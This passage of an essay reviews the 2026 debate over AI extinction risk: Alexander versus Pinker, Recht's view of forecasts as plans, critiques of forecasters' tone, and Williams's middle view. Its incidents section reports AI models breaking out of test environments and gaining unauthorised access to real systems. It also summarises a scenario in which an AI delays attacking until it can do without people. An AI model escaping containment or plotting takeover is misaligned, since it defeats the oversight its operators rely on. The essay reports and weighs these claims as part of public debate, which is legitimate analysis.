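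His second argument is that company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei's 2013 debate with Yudkowsky is one example. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei told the 80,000 Hours podcast that OpenAI's safety team so far consisted of himself and Christiano, and that he hoped AI companies could be brought to cooperate. He also hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money.

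This is further evidence that Amodei did not invent the danger to sell Claude, but it also helps critics who call doom forecasting insular. He had debated the danger with Yudkowsky, and four years later he discussed it on the podcast of an effective altruist charity. So he developed his concern partly in conversation with the small community whose influence those critics distrust.

Alexander's third argument is that any such plot would be "incredibly dumb". The reaction to Coxon supports him, since a senator proposed banning the product, and few marketing departments would choose a message with that result. Marcus thinks the message has attracted investment anyway, and writes that every time doomers scream that AI will kill us all, investors "toss in billions more". He doesn't show that the warnings caused the investment, and the companies' rapidly growing revenue could explain it just as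 well. Even if the warnings did cause it, companies can profit from warnings they gave for honest reasons. Alexander's argument is still the weakest of his three, because companies sometimes do foolish things.

Alexander's case refutes the claim that AI companies made up the danger. It is weaker against a milder claim, which Ball takes from the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe, that talk of extinction may provide a smokescreen for fraud, deepfakes and other present harms "whether intentionally or not". That could be true even if everyone involved were honest. Ball offers no evidence, however, on whether attention to extinction reduces or increases attention to those harms.

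People also questioned the critics' motives. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argued that industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated were promoting the story that AI safety is a corporate ploy. Johnston conceded that well-funded groups were promoting the warnings too. Suspect motives on either side do not refute its arguments. Some of the attacks on Coxon were certainly unfair. Marcus found false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, and a thread that called him a Democratic operative without real evidence.

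### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker had doubted stories of AI doom in print since at least his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. On 20 September 2026 Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's posts, challenged him to a public debate. Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or helping others to say, that people fear AI because they are male or paranoid, and that nobody should trust them because they live "unconventional lifestyles".

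In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined to debate, calling debates a spectator sport. He apologised for any offence and said he had attacked ideas, not people. But he stood by his claim that most doom scenarios were "preposterous", beginning with the AI that turns our bodies into paper clips. He also asked whether it would be better to bet on predictions that people can check. Betting is sensible for forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but it doesn't work for extinction, because anyone who correctly bet on extinction could not collect.

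The paper clip story is easy to criticize. It illustrates how a machine with a harmless-sounding goal might be dangerous, and newer arguments for concern, such as Carlsmith's, do not depend on it.

Pinker's more serious objection is to the idea of intelligence behind these scenarios. He says doomers treat intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through dull and then clever humans to AI, and ends in omniscience. In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. It is also limited by what it knows, and some knowledge comes only from observation and experiment.

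Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that his argument needed nothing so philosophical. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will surpass humans. He accepted that progress must level off eventually, but said that nobody had a compelling reason to expect this just below human level. He added that abilities tend to go together, since psychologists have found a general factor of intelligence in humans, rats and other animals, and the AIs that translate best also write the best sonnets.

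The correlation between AIs' abilities is weaker evidence than it looks when the AIs compared are from different generations. A child's height and vocabulary also rise together, though neither causes the other. AI companies try to improve many abilities at once, so newer models would be better at most things even if those abilities had little to do with one another. Alexander can accept this, because his argument requires only that the models keep improving. It matters more for anyone who infers from an AI's skill at mathematics that it will also be good at deceiving governments or winning wars.

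Alexander's answer also leaves half of Pinker's objection unanswered. However clever a machine is, it may have to run slow experiments to learn how a new virus spreads or how a crowd will behave. This could delay a takeover and give people time to notice one coming. It doesn't make a takeover impossible, since human scientists have become dangerous under the same limits.

Alexander then turned to Pinker's record, saying that Pinker had doubted in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would get much more intelligent. In 2022 the two took part in an argument about GPT-3, which could not reliably give the number of trophies on a table after someone added one to the two already there. According to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Pinker's side was more impressed by GPT-3's mistakes and the other side by its abilities. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such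 mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI could not infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

These predictions were wrong, so Pinker's doubts about the next generation of AI deserve less weight. The errors are much weaker evidence that he is wrong about the danger. In the 2022 exchange he also mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Readers of the post on the AI Alignment Forum complained, with some justification, that he had missed the argument. Bostrom's machine seeks resources because they are useful for almost any goal, so it needs no such lust. This criticism is of Pinker's reasoning, and it would stand even if his predictions about GPT-4 had been right.

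Pinker (2026) responded at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* on 23 November. He opened with the passage in *AI 2027* where the AI kills nearly everyone, then noted that Alexander had put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three. He observed that this made extinction likelier than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. The comparison conveys how large the estimate is but doesn't show that it is too high.

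Pinker is less careful with the dates. He writes that Alexander has given none, although Alexander's 2024 post on probabilities set a limit of 2100. He then introduces 2027, "about six weeks from now", as the most likely year according to *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* gave it as the most likely year for human-level AI, not for the end of the world. In the passage Pinker quotes, people die in mid-2030.

The rejoinder also disputes the numbers. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, quotes Pinker's description of such odds as "moods with decimal points". This is a form of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint, and it applies to the sceptics as well, because "preposterous" is also an estimate, and a reader can't tell whether it means 1% or one in a billion.

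Robbins also recounts a more practical disagreement. Pinker regards AI's dependence on people for chips and electricity as a safeguard, while Alexander thinks people will hand over control of both. *AI 2027* is partly consistent with Pinker's view, because its AI waits to attack until it has automated enough of the economy to manage without people. This dependence therefore offers some protection, but only while people run the factories and power stations. How long they will do so depends on robots and business decisions, which economists and engineers could study without settling what intelligence is.

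Neither Pinker nor Alexander thinks AI is safe. According to Robbins, both want governments to regulate it and neither wants a ban now, though Alexander thinks a permanent ban on AI smarter than humans will be necessary if alignment research fails. The safeguards Pinker proposes include making companies pay for the harm they cause, and Alexander wants limits on computing power.

Pinker believes that predictions of doom can themselves do harm. *A detailed critique of one section* quotes an earlier version of this argument, in which he cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among people who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, most agreed that the world's future looks grim, so we should concentrate on looking after ourselves and those we love. The survey can't show that the prediction caused the attitude, since people who already felt that way may be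 quicker to expect the end. Coxon's posts prompted at least one response of the opposite kind, when Sanders promised a law. Pinker's argument supports being careful about how one announces a danger, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

### Forecasts as plans

In *The Doom Franchise*, Ben Recht (2026) compared AI forecasts to *The Limits to Growth*, which used a computer model in the 1970s to warn of environmental collapse. Recht, who was teaching a graduate seminar on forecasting, thinks that charts and simulations give such prophecies an "illusory objectivity" and shut out people without the approved technical expertise. The comparison shows that a computer model can lend authority to a bad forecast. But Recht puts climate models in the same group, even though by his own account they draw on centuries of evidence. We therefore have to judge a computer forecast of disaster by what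 went into it.

Recht's more original claim is that scenarios such as *AI 2027* are "design documents, not forecasts". He argues that their authors collect what engineers, executives and investors say they plan to build, companies then spend trillions of dollars building it, and people admire the authors' foresight.

If Recht is right, the forecasters deserve less credit for their record, and their success in predicting AI's abilities is little evidence of good judgement on anything else. But their forecasts of AI's abilities become more believable, because builders' plans are good evidence of what will soon be built, especially if the builders have the money. Plans are still imperfect evidence because projects run late, as Todd found when he checked company leaders' forecasts.

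The claim is less convincing when applied to the catastrophe. Recht writes that the companies want a "machine god" that will either kill us all or keep us as pets, but he offers no evidence that anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI wants to die, and Coxon describes colleagues who are privately afraid. No company planned the attack on Hugging Face either. Recht's argument does undermine the idea that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does. If it is coming because companies have decided to build it, they could change their minds or governments could stop them, which is roughly what Coxon was asking for.

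### Too calm to believe

Wennerberg blames forecasters' tone for their difficulty in convincing people that they are sincere. Hubinger reported a 10% chance of human extinction in the tone one might use to mention that many Anthropic employees like the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, and Shlegeris put his 20% into a long post full of careful qualifications. Wennerberg writes that anyone who really expected this would be out of their mind with fear, not "making pretty charts about it". Nobody doubts the sincerity of the Stop AI protesters, some of whom lived in homeless shelters so that they could campaign.

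This seems right as an account of why the public is unmoved, but it is weak evidence of what the forecasters believe. Doctors discuss a patient's chances of survival calmly, and people who live with serious risks for years mostly stop panicking about them. Kokotajlo and Coxon are calm in public too, though both risked a lot of money. Forecasters also have reason to think that panic would not help them, because Cegłowski's audience learned to distrust prophets who look and sound like a cult. Even if their calm proved they were insincere, that would not change the size of the danger.

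Wennerberg also suspects that forecasters secretly enjoy the apocalypse. The AI Futures Project has published several possible futures, including "Plan A", in which humanity slows down and builds superintelligence in 2040. That story ends with friends drinking champagne at an End of the World Party. "Plan S", in which people don't build superintelligence, gets a few short paragraphs, and the authors consider it unrealistic. If Wennerberg is right, this enjoyment would be another selection effect, since forecasters would spend years imagining dramatic futures in detail and hardly any time on dull ones. The authors may instead think that no government would choose Plan S. Either way, a future can seem likelier merely because someone has described it at length.

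### What the 2026 incidents add

OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that summer that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. These incidents are evidence that AI agents will sometimes do serious, forbidden things in pursuit of a goal, a claim that earlier critics could treat as speculation. They don't establish how likely extinction is. Someone who starts at 10% and thinks such incidents are twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't should move to about 18%. But the 10% was a guess, and nobody knows whether "twice" is right.

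The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, objected to saying the AI had "gone rogue". OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking, its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and they could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. This makes the incident weaker evidence of what AI can do against determined opposition. But it offers little reassurance, because a forecast of disaster could still come true if the people in charge are careless, even if the AI could not defeat careful people.

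Both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails, Fortune reported. Some of their staff were worried. Two current Anthropic employees replied to Coxon in agreement, and OpenAI's chief scientist said something similar, according to Marcus. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private.

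That account of private fear comes from one former employee, who gave no names or numbers, so it can't show how common the fear is. People whose own models have escaped from a test have good reason to worry about the next model, but their fear doesn't mean they know how likely that model is to kill everyone.

### Right about the direction

The philosopher Dan Williams took a position between the two camps. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) sets out three claims that many people in AI safety share: AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. Williams agrees that AI will take over more AI research, become more capable and change the world a great deal, but he doubts that this will happen as fast or go as far as the three claims say.

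Williams calls this "responsible" scepticism because he starts by acknowledging how much AI can do. He doesn't call today's systems fancy autocomplete or predict that progress is about to stall. He also accepts that the forecasters seem to have predicted AI's abilities better than many of their critics have. His general reason for doubt is that extraordinary things rarely happen, and the largest and fastest transformation in human history would be extraordinary.

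Williams himself cites a partial answer to the question of speed. METR found that the length of software tasks AI can do doubled about every seven months from 2019, and has doubled every three to four months since 2024. Speed remains unproven outside such tests, in laboratories, factories and government offices, where an AI has to wait for experiments, deliveries and permissions. The forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 can soon be checked, which will show whether the first of his three claims is too strong.

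None of the three claims is about extinction. Someone could accept all of them and still expect the machines to do what we ask, so being right about the direction of AI progress doesn't make a person right about doom. Faster progress does raise the risk, because engineers have a much better chance of fixing dangerous faults that appear over 20 years than faults that all appear in one. Williams admits that he knows of no conclusive argument for scepticism. He concludes that sceptics must accept that the other side might be right, and that societies should give this possibility heavy weight when they decide what to do.
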